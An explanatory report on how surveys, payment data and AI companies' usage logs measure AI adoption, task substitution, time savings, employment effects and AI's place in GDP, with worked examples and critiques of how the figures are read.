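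Some companies measure AI adoption by looking at what businesses buy instead of surveying them. Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for other companies, publishes the share of businesses in its data that paid for an AI product in a given month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts that share at 55.9% in September 2026, more than twice the BTOS rate at the time. Payment data has the advantage that no respondent has to remember a purchase or decide what counts as AI. But it misses free chatbots and includes subscriptions that nobody uses, and Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, nevertheless described the result as more than half of "all businesses", and a busy minister could easily make the same mistake.

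### Europe and Britain

Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, found that 20.0% of EU enterprises with at least ten people used AI in 2025. Most businesses are smaller than that, so the figure leaves them out. In the United States, excluding smaller businesses would barely change the rate, because businesses with 10 to 19 employees use AI about as often as those with one to four. The same may not be true in Europe.

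The British government found a higher rate and faster growth. In the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), 32% of businesses used AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026. The formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so sampling error cannot explain the doubling.

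During those months the BTOS rate was between 17% and 20%. The gap is weak evidence that British businesses were far ahead of American ones, because the surveys were conducted differently. British respondents could ask a telephone interviewer what a question meant, while BTOS respondents filled in an online form alone. Wording also matters, since changing a few words in the American survey added 7 points. Growth between two waves of the British survey is safer to interpret than the gap between the two countries' surveys. Even so, the British government commissioned the research partly to see whether its own plan for spreading AI was working, so it has a stake in the answer.

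### Use that employers do not count

Business surveys will miss AI use that employees don't tell anybody about, but worker surveys may pick it up. In 2024, interviewers for the European Working Conditions Survey questioned about 36,600 workers face to face in 35 countries. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found that 12% of them used generative AI for their job, with national rates ranging from under 3% to about 25%. Henseke also compared the workers' answers with what enterprises had told Eurostat.

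A higher rate of AI use among workers than among businesses suggests that some workers hide their use, but does not prove it. Henseke cites an earlier British study in which 24% of workers used AI software at work by the second quarter of 2024. The British government's survey in early 2025 found only 16% of businesses using AI. Secret use could explain the gap, but it could also arise because a few large employers account for many of the workers, as in the example of the ten firms.

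Looking at which workers use AI is more informative. Large enterprises adopt AI most often, so if employers decided who uses it, workplace size should matter a good deal. Henseke found that the link between how much AI could help with a job's tasks and whether workers used it was stronger for those with degrees, those doing abstract work, and those with a say in workplace decisions, but not for those in larger workplaces. Henseke considers this consistent with informal use that starts with workers, a pattern that Arntz and colleagues found in German data linking employers with their employees.

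Bick and colleagues read the European evidence differently. They compared Europe with the United States and found that encouragement from employers was the main predictor of differences between countries. Employers who encourage AI know about at least some of its use. Both accounts could be right if managers promote AI in some firms and workers bring it in themselves in others.

Employers also know about some AI use that they do not count. In the BTOS supplement, 23% of firms reported that their workers used AI in work tasks, but only 18% reported using AI in a business function. One person at each firm answered both questions, so respondents knew about the workers' use. Apparently some did not think that a colleague's use of a chatbot meant that "this business" used AI. That is a reasonable reading of the question, and it lowers the official rate.

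Hidden use was probably a bigger problem in the early days. Surveys in 2023 and 2024 found many employees using AI without their managers' knowledge or approval. Allen doubts that this still explains much, since executives themselves now report so much AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey across four countries that 69% of firms use AI.

### Do businesses know what they will do next?

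The Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), Highfill and Samuels compared the expected rates with the actual rates six months later. On average, the two were within 2 percentage points of each other, though accuracy varied greatly between industries, according to BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*.

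Two points was an easy target when few businesses used AI. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share of users to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Starting from 3.7%, they expected a rise of at least 0.9 points and got about 0.5. A prediction of no change would have been almost as accurate.

The forecast from late 2025 was more impressive. At the time, 18% of businesses were using AI and over 20% expected to be using it within six months. Just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, so a prediction of no change would have been about three points too low. Businesses in finance and professional services, the heaviest users among the large industries, still underestimated how fast they would adopt AI.

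Highfill and Samuels describe a learning curve, in which adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then faster, and finally about as fast. They rightly want a longer series before calling this a trend. The change of wording also makes forecasts harder to check. A business that predicted in summer 2025 whether it would use AI in production answered a broader question six months later, so nobody can properly compare the two answers.

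Accurate totals also do not mean that individual businesses forecast well. If 20 firms in 100 expect to use AI and 20 do, they may not be the same 20. The Census Bureau could check, because it contacts each business every 12 weeks, so a business that replies regularly reports its actual use 24 weeks after making its forecast.

Highfill and Samuels also compared early adopters' reasons for using AI between 2016 and 2018, as reported in the 2019 Annual Business Survey, with later changes in each industry's output, inputs and productivity. Productivity grew faster in industries where firms had put relatively more emphasis on expanding their range of goods or services. In industries where firms had wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall significantly compared with other industries, though these industries used more capital and bought in fewer services.

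That is weak evidence against automation, because even in 2023 fewer than 4% of businesses reported using AI in production. Changes in an industry after 2018 therefore depended mostly on firms that did not use AI. A few early adopters could have automated a great deal without changing the industry's figures.

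## What is AI used for, and how much of its ability goes unused?

A yes-or-no adoption rate becomes less useful as more people say yes. About 80% of American chief executives use generative AI at work, so their adoption rate can rise by only about 20 points, however much more they do with it. The rate also doesn't reflect improvements in AI. If next year's software could draft an entire audit report and accountants still used it only to tidy their letters, adoption would stay the same while more of AI's ability went unused.

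To measure capability use, researchers need a list of the tasks people do, an estimate of what current AI can do on each task, and a record of which tasks people use it for. Suppose a bookkeeper has ten tasks that each take the same time. AI could help with six and she uses it for three, so her capability use is one half. If a new model can help with nine, her capability use falls to a third, even though she works as before.

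American researchers usually take their list of tasks from O*NET, a database that the Department of Labor sponsors. It lists nearly 20,000 tasks and about 2,000 broader work activities, along with the occupations each belongs to.

The estimate of ability comes from exposure scores, which predict how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it there. Eloundou and colleagues produced some of the most widely used scores by judging whether a language model as capable as GPT-4, which came out in 2023, could at least double a worker's productivity on a task. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic (2026), its Claude models could work on their own for hours. Researchers who repeated the scoring with newer models also got notably different results. A gap between the old scores and actual use therefore probably understates how much of today's AI ability goes unused.

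### Asking workers about their tasks

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and Tyler Schumacher report detailed data on actual use in an August 2026 working paper, published by Equitable Growth, that draws on four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026. About 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 answer each round online for a small payment. They come from a commercial panel rather than a random sample, so the researchers weight the answers to match the government's Current Population Survey on age, education, income, occupation and other characteristics. Paid online volunteers might still be unusually keen on AI, but the survey's figures for ChatGPT use agree closely with those from a survey that sampled home addresses at random.

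Each worker types in a job title, which software matches to an official occupation. The survey then lists the ten most important activities for that occupation. Workers tick the ones they do, 4.7 on average, and those who use AI also tick the ones it regularly helps with. If 200 respondents write research reports and 120 of them regularly use AI to help, the adoption rate for that activity is 60%. The survey misses activities outside the top ten and AI that people don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions, so the researchers treat their rates as a lower bound.

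They also explain how these rates could help to estimate AI's effect on productivity. The total gain is Σ ωag, summed over all tasks, where ω is a task's share of all work, a is the share of workers who use AI for it, and g is the productivity gain of those who do. If a task makes up 10% of all work, 40% of workers use AI for it, and AI makes them 25% more productive, it adds 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 1% to output. The survey measures a directly but gives only a rough figure for ω, because it doesn't record how long people spend on each task. The figure for g has to come from experiments or from workers' own estimates of the time they save.

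### Widespread but shallow

Bick and colleagues describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". People in nearly every kind of job use it, but rarely for most of their work. The most common use is reading documents to gather technical information, and even so, 39% of people who do that task don't use AI for it. For more than half of all tasks, fewer than one in five workers use it. Nobody reported using it to drive a truck or collect samples from patients.

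Some occupations still have very high adoption rates. For example, 82% of network administrators use AI, although no single task in the survey has a rate above 61.3%. This is possible because people in the same occupation use AI for different tasks.

People who do the same task also differ a great deal in whether they use AI for it. The task explains only 11% of the variation in use. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%, but adding the identity of the worker raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for many tasks and others for almost none, and demographic data does little to predict which.

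One possible reason is that people learn to use AI on one task and then try it on others. To test this, the researchers looked at workers whose other tasks were ones people often use AI for. When this made AI use on a worker's other tasks 10 points higher, use on the task in question was 5 to 7 points higher. But the researchers could compare workers only within broad occupational groups, because people in the same narrow occupation have much the same tasks, so some of the effect may come from keen users choosing jobs with more computer work. If learning is the main reason, AI use will spread to more tasks even if the models stop improving.

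### Where exposure and use part ways

The best exposure scores explain about half of the differences in AI use between occupations, while one from 2018 explains less than 1%. Even a good score can be far out for a particular job. These predictions come from the most generous of Eloundou's scores:

| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries | 61.0% | 16.8% |
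| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |
| Special education teachers | 38.6% | 70.9% |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers handle confidential records under strict rules, while executives and teachers can decide how they work. This is plausible, but the survey has no data on workplace rules to test it. The figure for construction equipment operators is harder to believe. The researchers included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, for which the margin of error can exceed 20 points, so some of the largest gaps are likely to be flukes.

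The table also cannot show how much of AI's ability goes unused overall. Each occupation's predicted rate is based on the rates in other occupations with similar scores, so even if everyone used AI far too little, the average occupation would still match its prediction.

In a more direct comparison, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely by itself. Their estimates were generally higher than the share of their occupation's tasks for which Anthropic had observed people using Claude, and lower than the share that exposure scores suggest. By the users' own account, much of AI's ability goes unused, but nobody can yet put a reliable percentage on it. About 30% of these users worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and Anthropic's data leaves out what people do with other companies' AI.

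### From conversations to statistics

Anthropic compiles regular statistics from its usage logs, called the Anthropic Economic Index. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) uses a random sample of a million conversations from one week in August 2025. The sample came from free and individual paid accounts and excluded conversations that Anthropic had flagged as possible safety violations. Because the researchers sampled conversations rather than people, someone who started fifty conversations that week counted fifty times as much as someone who started one.

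Next, Claude sorts the conversations, because matching a million of them to 20,000 tasks by hand would be impractical. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, arranged the tasks in a tree. Claude picks a broad branch, then narrower ones, until it reaches a single task. A request to reconcile a bank statement might go from finance to accounting to a particular bookkeeping task.

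To protect privacy, Anthropic publishes only totals and removes small groups. In the 2025 report, it left out any combination of country and task with fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts. A rare task in a small country can therefore be missing from the figures even though a few people there use Claude for it.

Finally, Anthropic works out each conversation's country from the internet address and calculates an index:

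usage index = country's share of Claude conversations ÷ its share of the working-age population

The United States had 21.6% of conversations and about 6% of the working-age population in the countries covered, so its index was 3.62. India's was 0.27. The index compares countries with each other, so if use doubled everywhere, every country's index would stay the same. It can also reflect a few very active accounts. Utah came second among American states, just behind Washington, DC. Appel and colleagues found that a notable part of Utah's use might be coordinated abuse, although they believe this did not drive the result.

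Replacing the AI model that classifies the conversations can cause a break in series, much as rewording a survey question does. In August 2025 the newer model classified 49% of conversations as mostly handing a task over to Claude. Appel and colleagues ran the older model on the same conversations and got 45%. A company with logs can always make this kind of comparison, but the Census Bureau had none when it reworded its AI question.

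### Three companies, three ways of counting

OpenAI and Microsoft also publish figures from their own data, but they count different things. The table combines descriptions by Bick and colleagues with those in *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

| Company | What it sorts into tasks | What it publishes for countries |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A whole conversation with Claude, assigned to one task | Claude use relative to working-age population |
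| OpenAI | One message to ChatGPT, read with the ten before it | Rank by ChatGPT messages per person |
| Microsoft | A whole conversation with its Copilot assistant, divided among all matching activities | Share of working-age people using any of 19 AI services |

Microsoft's country figure is the closest to an ordinary adoption rate, because it covers rival products as well as Microsoft's own. For tasks, *Working with AI* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, separates what the user wants from what the AI does. When a user asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI is training the user to operate it.

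The unit used to measure AI use matters more as AI becomes more independent. The median chat in which Claude produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, according to Anthropic. In Claude Code, a tool that works with less supervision, the median session has a single instruction. A company that counted messages could therefore record less use as its AI did more of the work. Counting conversations would give a quick explanation the same weight as building an app, which takes about fifteen times as much computing.

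A task's share of conversations also depends on how many people do the task and how many conversations each of them needs. Suppose 60% of workers write emails, and a fifth of them use AI for it, with one conversation each a week. Another 5% debug software, and 60% of them use AI for it, with ten conversations each a week. Then 12% of all workers use AI for email and only 3% use it for debugging, but debugging accounts for 71% of the conversations.

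### Too much editing

Published figures on the tasks people use AI for agree poorly. Bick and colleagues compared how each source divides AI use among 332 work activities. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.38 between companies, and from 0.10 to 0.34 between the companies and the survey. When the researchers compared only the ranking of the activities, the correlations rose to between 0.35 and 0.69. The sources therefore agree fairly well on which activities are common, but differ greatly on the size of a few large categories.

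In OpenAI's data, the largest category is "Edit written materials or documents", with 15% of messages. Only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which the government's database lists this activity. Many more people edit, but the database usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report. The sorting software has the conversation but typically not the person's occupation. If an economics professor wants help analysing data for a paper, the matching entry in the database would be "Research topics in area of expertise". The software might instead choose an entry for data analysis, which the database doesn't list for economics professors.

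Several studies have used the logs to work out which occupations use AI, but this method would credit the professor's request to data analysts. Anthropic's own data points to the same problem. Managers made up 23% of the people in its survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions, presumably because managers mostly use Claude for other tasks.

The survey has the opposite weakness. Its largest category is "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", which suggests that managers use AI but gives little idea of what they do with it. Logs are probably the better source for activities such as editing, and surveys for occupations. (Deming also co-wrote OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, so the criticism does not come from a rival camp.)

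### What logs add and what they leave out

Usage logs contain what people typed and when, so they don't rely on anyone's memory and can reveal changes that a quarterly survey would miss. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, and on 14 April 2026, just before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Logs can also show how people respond to a new feature. After Claude gained web search in March 2025, the share of conversations about searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49%.

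But a log covers only one company's products. If an accountant uses ChatGPT at work and Claude at home, Anthropic has only the conversations from home. Its logs also include a lot of personal use, which makes up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and nearly half at weekends. Handa and colleagues acknowledged that a question about nutrition could come from a dietitian or from someone on a diet, and their method matched both to a dietitian's work. In January 2026, Anthropic began to separate work, study and personal use (Anthropic, 2026), although the software still has to infer the purpose from the text.

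The companies also choose what to publish about products they sell. OpenAI publishes the ranking of countries but not their rates of use, and Google has not released task-level data for its Gemini models, so Bick and colleagues had to leave Gemini out. Anthropic publishes enough data for outsiders to find problems with its categories, but it still decides which results to emphasise. In its June 2026 report, it highlights that people who delegate the most to Claude are the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. These were Claude users who chose to answer a survey, and Anthropic concedes that enthusiasts may delegate more. Several AI companies promised at a 2026 summit in New Delhi to publish statistics on use, but they can still choose which ones.

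### Comparing countries

Exposure predicts AI use better between countries than between occupations. Murugan and colleagues calculated exposure for 141 countries by weighting each occupation's score by its share of the country's jobs. Luxembourg, with its large financial sector, scored highest, at 0.37, and Burundi, where subsistence farming dominates, scored lowest, at 0.14. These scores explained 77% of the variation in Claude use per person, 81% in OpenAI's rankings and 61% in Microsoft's adoption rates. A country with a score 0.10 higher than another's typically had about 12 times as much Claude use per person and a Microsoft adoption rate about 20 percentage points higher.

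A country's mix of jobs may not determine how much AI its people use, because countries with many office jobs also tend to be rich, with better internet connections and more money for subscriptions. Once the researchers took account of income and the share of white-collar jobs, knowing how exposed a country's jobs were to AI added almost nothing to their predictions of AI use. They also had to assume that a given job is equally exposed everywhere, so a bookkeeper with paper ledgers gets the same score as one whose records are all online. A government that wants to know how much of AI's ability its workers leave unused would still have to ask them.

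### Use is not output

Even a complete record of use would not show what people gained from it. Using software to analyze Claude conversations, Anthropic found that 93% produced something, such as an explanation, a document or a piece of code. The software could not detect whether a user then sent a document to a client or deleted it.

Suppose a software firm's programmers use AI to write three times as much code as before, but the people who must review and test it before release can handle only a third more. The firm then releases a third more software, and the rest of the new code waits in a queue. An agency that used the amount of code written to estimate growth in finished software would report 200% instead of 33%, about six times the actual figure.

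## Can surveys show whether AI is replacing human tasks?

Surveys can show that AI is doing tasks people used to do, and roughly how often. They are much worse at showing how this affects jobs, because most jobs involve many tasks and an employer who automates one can respond in several ways.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A new technology may take over some of them, speed up others and create new ones. In the imaginary accounting firm, software took over the bookkeeper's sorting of transactions. It might also help her write letters to clients faster, and give her the new task of catching the software's mistakes. Whether the firm then needs more or fewer bookkeepers depends on the combined effect of these changes, and on whether cheaper bookkeeping brings in more clients.

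Pay can change as well. Equitable Growth explains that work a technology can take over tends to lose value, while necessary work it cannot do tends to gain it. If software sorts every firm's transactions, sorting quickly is worth little, but a bookkeeper who can get reluctant clients to hand over receipts may earn more.

The Labor Department updates O*NET, the source of most American task lists, in batches, and several years can pass before it returns to a particular occupation. This delay matters mainly for new tasks, since the tasks that AI takes over are already on the list. If a bookkeeper now spends every Friday checking the software's entries, O*NET may have no matching task, and a survey based on it would record the tasks she lost but miss this new one.

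### What businesses told the Census Bureau

The Census Bureau asked businesses directly whether AI was replacing human tasks, in a supplement to the BTOS that ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. Bonney and colleagues report an adoption rate of 18% (32% when weighted by employment) from the same roughly 117,000 replies.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) listed 15 business functions and asked firms where they had used AI in the past six months. Firms that had used it in none of them skipped the questions about its effects. The Bureau asked the rest what AI had done for them, and they could tick any of three answers: that it did a task an employee used to do, that it helped an employee with a task, or that it brought in a task no employee had done before. They could also tick "none of the above".

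Firms that ticked the first option then said whether AI had taken over a small, moderate or large number of tasks. A separate question covered older software and equipment, since AI often takes over from another program rather than a person. Finally, firms said whether AI had increased, decreased or not changed their total employment.

Tabarrok reports that 44% of firms using AI said it supplemented an employee's task, 11% said it introduced a new task, and 10% said it performed a task that an employee used to do. The figures in Bonney and colleagues' summary look quite different, with 66% of firms using AI solely to supplement employees' tasks and 91% using it at least partly for that.

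The two sets of figures are consistent if the second leaves out firms that ticked "none of the above". If, for example, 48% of AI users reported some effect on tasks, the 44% who said AI supplemented a task make up about 91% of that group, and the 10% who said it replaced one make up about 21%. It would then be correct to report that AI had replaced employees' tasks at 2% of all businesses, at 10% of those using AI, or at 21% of those where AI had changed any task. Readers can't interpret a figure for replacement without knowing which group of firms it describes.

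Effects on employment were rarer still. Among firms using AI, 2.3% said it had increased their total employment, 2.0% said it had decreased it, and 95.7% reported no change. These answers give the direction of a change but not its size, so a shop that hires one assistant would offset a bank that cuts 2,000 clerks. Tabarrok found much the same result when weighting firms by number of workers, but this only partly solves the problem, because the bank's weight depends on how many people it employs, not how many it cut.

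The average also depends mostly on firms that do little with AI. Some 64% of adopters had changed nothing in the business to use it, and 57% used it in three functions or fewer. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more functions, or had invested more in it, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. After they allowed for both factors, workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts. This suggests that a firm is more likely to cut jobs after reorganising around AI than after giving everyone a chatbot, though the evidence is only a correlation.

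### Did replacement fall in two years?

The Bureau had asked similar questions between December 2023 and February 2024, and Bonney, Breaux and colleagues reported the results in *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*.

| | 2023–24 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI users where AI did a task an employee used to do | 26.6% | 10% |
| Share of those firms where it took over a small number of tasks | 84.6% | 71% |
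| a moderate number | 13.0% | 22% |
| a large number | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| Share of AI users where AI increased employment | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| decreased employment | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| did not change employment | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Replacement seems to have fallen by more than half between the two supplements, but the Bureau had changed the question. In the first supplement, firms answered yes or no to whether AI performed tasks that employees used to do in producing goods or services. In the second, replacement was one option on a list, and the question covered every part of the business. People usually choose fewer items from a list than they say yes to when asked about each one separately. The group of firms using AI had also changed, because many more businesses used it by 2025 and the new users may have used it less.

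Tabarrok thinks substitution is deepening because, among firms that said AI had replaced tasks, the share reporting a large number rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. But the new question had made this group smaller. Among all AI users, the share hardly changed, going from 0.6% to 0.7%. The second figure is also based on only about 150 respondents.

The second supplement also dropped the answer "do not know". In 2023–24 only 8.1% of AI-using firms said they did not know whether AI had replaced any tasks, but they employed 37% of the workers at such firms. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) describes test interviews in which some respondents worked in finance or accounting and did not know the company's technical plans. In 2025 a respondent like this had to guess, tick "none of the above" or leave the question blank. The answers are therefore probably least reliable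 for large employers, where replacement would affect the most people.

### What executives expect

Senior executives ought to know more. Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 of them the same questions in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee.

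These are shares of all firms, including the 31% that did not use AI. If fewer than 10% of all firms saw an effect on employment, and all of those used AI, then up to 14% of AI users saw one. That is still a small minority, but it is about three times the 4.3% in the BTOS, which covered only six months.

The executives expected larger effects in the next three years. On average they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. The second figure is less precise than it looks, because the executives chose from five categories and the researchers turned these into numbers. They counted a small cut, of less than 5%, as 2.5%, and a large one as 7.5%. About 18% of firms expected a small cut and 8% a large one:

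0.18 × 2.5% + 0.08 × 7.5% = 1.05%

Firms that expected to grow reduced the average expected fall in employment to 0.7%. If the large cuts averaged 10% instead of 7.5%, the expected fall would be about 0.9%.

About 3,000 employees in the United States answered the survey, and they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The fair comparison is with American executives, who expected a cut of 1.2%. Executives make the hiring plans, so their forecast probably deserves more weight. Yotzov and colleagues also show that the American and British executives have been good at predicting their firms' sales and employment a year ahead.

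But isolating AI's effect over three years is harder than forecasting next year's headcount. In the first BTOS supplement, 12.6% of the firms that expected to use AI expected it to change their employment within six months. Two years later, only 4.3% of AI users reported any such change. The two figures cover different sets of firms, but businesses seem to have expected the effects too soon.

Results from other business surveys conflict on whether cuts have begun. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives and found little sign of a near-term fall in overall employment. Large companies expected to cut staff and small ones to add a few, while routine clerical jobs were declining. S&P Global found that the share of firms where AI had lowered headcount over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share where it had raised headcount. This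 figure also counts firms rather than jobs, so it cannot show how many people were affected.

### Two hours a week

In August 2026 the Census Bureau published figures on how much time AI saves. They came from the March 2026 round of its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, which questions people at home, rather than from the BTOS. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. Of these, 70% had used it in the previous week, or about 39% of all workers.

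The Bureau asked only this last group how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without AI. A quarter said less than one hour, 31% said one to two, 15% said three to four, and another 15% said more than four. 10% said AI saved no time, and 3% said it added time.

CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026) mistakenly treated "about a third" as the share of all on-the-job AI users who saved one to two hours. That would be roughly 18% of workers, but the correct figure is 12%. The Bureau's own headline, about completing "tasks" one to two hours faster, could mislead readers in a different way, because the question was about people's work as a whole, not each task.

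If "more than four hours" means six on average, workers who had used AI that week saved about two hours each. Averaged over all workers, that is about three quarters of an hour, or 2% of a normal working week. Using a separate survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) similarly estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that generative AI saved 2.16% of all working hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.62% a year earlier.

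The agreement is encouraging, but both surveys require workers to imagine doing the same work without AI. The accountants who now use software to read every lease in full might say it saves them ten hours, although without it they would never have read the leases. Some AI-assisted tasks also take longer than before, about one in six in the July 2026 survey of 1,106 workers reported in Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026).

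In a survey by Epoch AI, a research group, one in five workers said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. This share is much higher than the BTOS figures, partly because Epoch surveyed workers rather than businesses, and many workers have large employers. Epoch also counted tasks that contractors used to do, while the BTOS asked only about tasks that an employee had done.

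### Six hours out of forty

Suppose AI takes over six of a bookkeeper's 40 hours a week, or 15% of her old job, and she fills them with other work. Task substitution is real, but her hours and the firm's headcount are unchanged. This seems to be common. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Half of small business workers use AI* (2026) reports that six in ten AI users who finished tasks faster put the time into more and better work. (The Chamber represents businesses, which would much rather publish this finding than the opposite one.)

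Suppose the firm has seven bookkeepers, each with the same six hours freed. Together they used to do 280 hours of work a week. AI now does 42 of those hours, which leaves 238, and six people working 40 hours each can do 240. When one of the seven leaves for another job, the firm doesn't replace them, so it employs one fewer bookkeeper even though nobody has lost a job to AI.

A survey could easily miss this. The partner who fills in the form might answer that AI decreased employment, but might also answer that it did not, since the bookkeeper chose to leave. If the bookkeeper left seven months ago, the departure falls outside the six months that the BTOS question covers. A worker survey would reach the six who stayed, and they would report saving time. It might also reach the person who would have got the seventh job, but that person could not know that the job would have existed.

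Reduced hiring may well be the usual way that AI lowers employment. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British executives who expected job cuts how they would make them, and the executives expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

### Why the answers cannot settle cause

To say how AI affected employment, a manager has to know what employment would have been without it. The accounting firm might gain clients and keep its staff at twenty. Without AI, it might have hired two more people, or it might have lost its clients to a cheaper rival and let five people go. AI would have prevented two hires in the first case and saved five jobs in the second, but the partner would probably answer "did not change" in both.

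Some of the effects also occur in firms that never answer the question. A firm without AI that loses its clients to a rival and closes won't respond to the survey, and if it stayed open, it would skip the questions about AI's effects. Bonney and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out AI users' competitors, which may lose business, and AI users' suppliers, which may gain it. The executive survey leaves out new firms, where AI may be creating jobs. Because some of these omissions hide losses and others hide gains, the published figures could make AI's effects look better or worse than they are.

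Managers may also have reasons to credit or blame AI. *Much Ado About... What, Precisely?* quotes Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, on companies that attribute layoffs to AI. Cappelli thinks these companies have not yet handed the work to AI. He says "they're just hoping" and think investors want to hear it. The payments company Block is a harder case because its head, Jack Dorsey, claimed the change was already under way there. Managers have less reason to impress investors in a confidential government survey, but one who overhired in a good year may still sincerely prefer to blame AI.

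Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't cannot by itself show whether AI is replacing human tasks. In the first supplement, 28.9% of AI users expected to add staff in the next six months, against 15.7% of non-users. AI may not have caused this difference. Bonney and colleagues cite earlier research which found that firms using AI were already growing faster before adoption took off, and they make no claim about cause.

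### Designs that do better

Randomised experiments deal with this problem best. If researchers assign the software at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and a difference in their work is probably due to AI. Noy and Zhang used this method in 2023 and found that access to ChatGPT made people more productive at writing assignments. But such an experiment cannot show whether employers would later hire fewer writers.

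Researchers can also put an experiment inside a survey by randomly varying the situation described to each manager. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports such an experiment on entry-level hiring, conducted in a mid-2026 postal survey of German chief executives. This design provides a comparison group, but it measures only what managers say they would do.

Payroll records show what employers did. Suppose a company's young customer-service staff fall from 100 to 80, while its young staff in jobs that AI can hardly do fall from 100 to 95. A bad year for the company should affect both groups, so we compare 80 with 95, a relative fall of about 16%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a relative fall of this size among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, using records from the payroll company ADP and allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. The Stanford Digital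 Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) now tracks employment in the same records by age and exposure.

This is better evidence than a manager's opinion, but it is not proof. The researchers know how exposed an occupation is to AI but not whether a particular employer used it, and something else could have affected the same occupations at the same time. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard measured the effects of chatbots on individual workers and workplaces and found almost no effect on pay or employment as of 2024. Both results may be right, since the American result concerns a small group of young workers and the Danish result is an average.

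Spending records and job advertisements can reveal cuts that payroll data would miss. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses firms' spending to study how they replace bought-in labour with AI, and warns that its results show patterns within firms, not across the whole economy. Teutloff and colleagues found that after ChatGPT appeared, demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20–50%, while demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. The BTOS leaves out freelancers, so it would not have recorded the translators' losses.

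Job advertisements are also useful because a firm that decides not to replace its seventh bookkeeper never posts the vacancy. The Federal Reserve (2026) looked for this in American job postings and found no large overall effect from AI. It cautioned that some occupations might still have suffered badly if employers had moved their vacancies to other kinds of work without reducing the total.

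## Where does AI appear in GDP?

National accountants already count most of the money that people and businesses spend on AI, but they record it under headings such as software, computers and business services. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the American accounts have no line for AI. Working out what AI adds to GDP therefore requires tracing the payments one at a time.

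### Four payments

GDP is consumption plus investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. A payment for AI can enter this sum in several places or drop out of it.

Suppose an American student pays an American AI company $240 for a year's subscription. This is household consumption, so American GDP rises by $240. If a student in France buys the same subscription, the $240 is added to French GDP as consumption and subtracted as an import, so French GDP doesn't change. American GDP still rises by $240, because the subscription is an American export.

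If the accounting firm buys the same subscription, the $240 is a cost of producing its advice, like the flour in the baker's bread. The AI company's value added rises by $240 and the accounting firm's falls by $240, so GDP rises only if the firm sells more, or sells something worth more. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), gives a similar example. A software designer pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months and sells the finished software for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 comes from the AI provider and $75 from the designer. If the tool makes the designer more productive, the gain goes into the designer's profits, where nobody can identify it.

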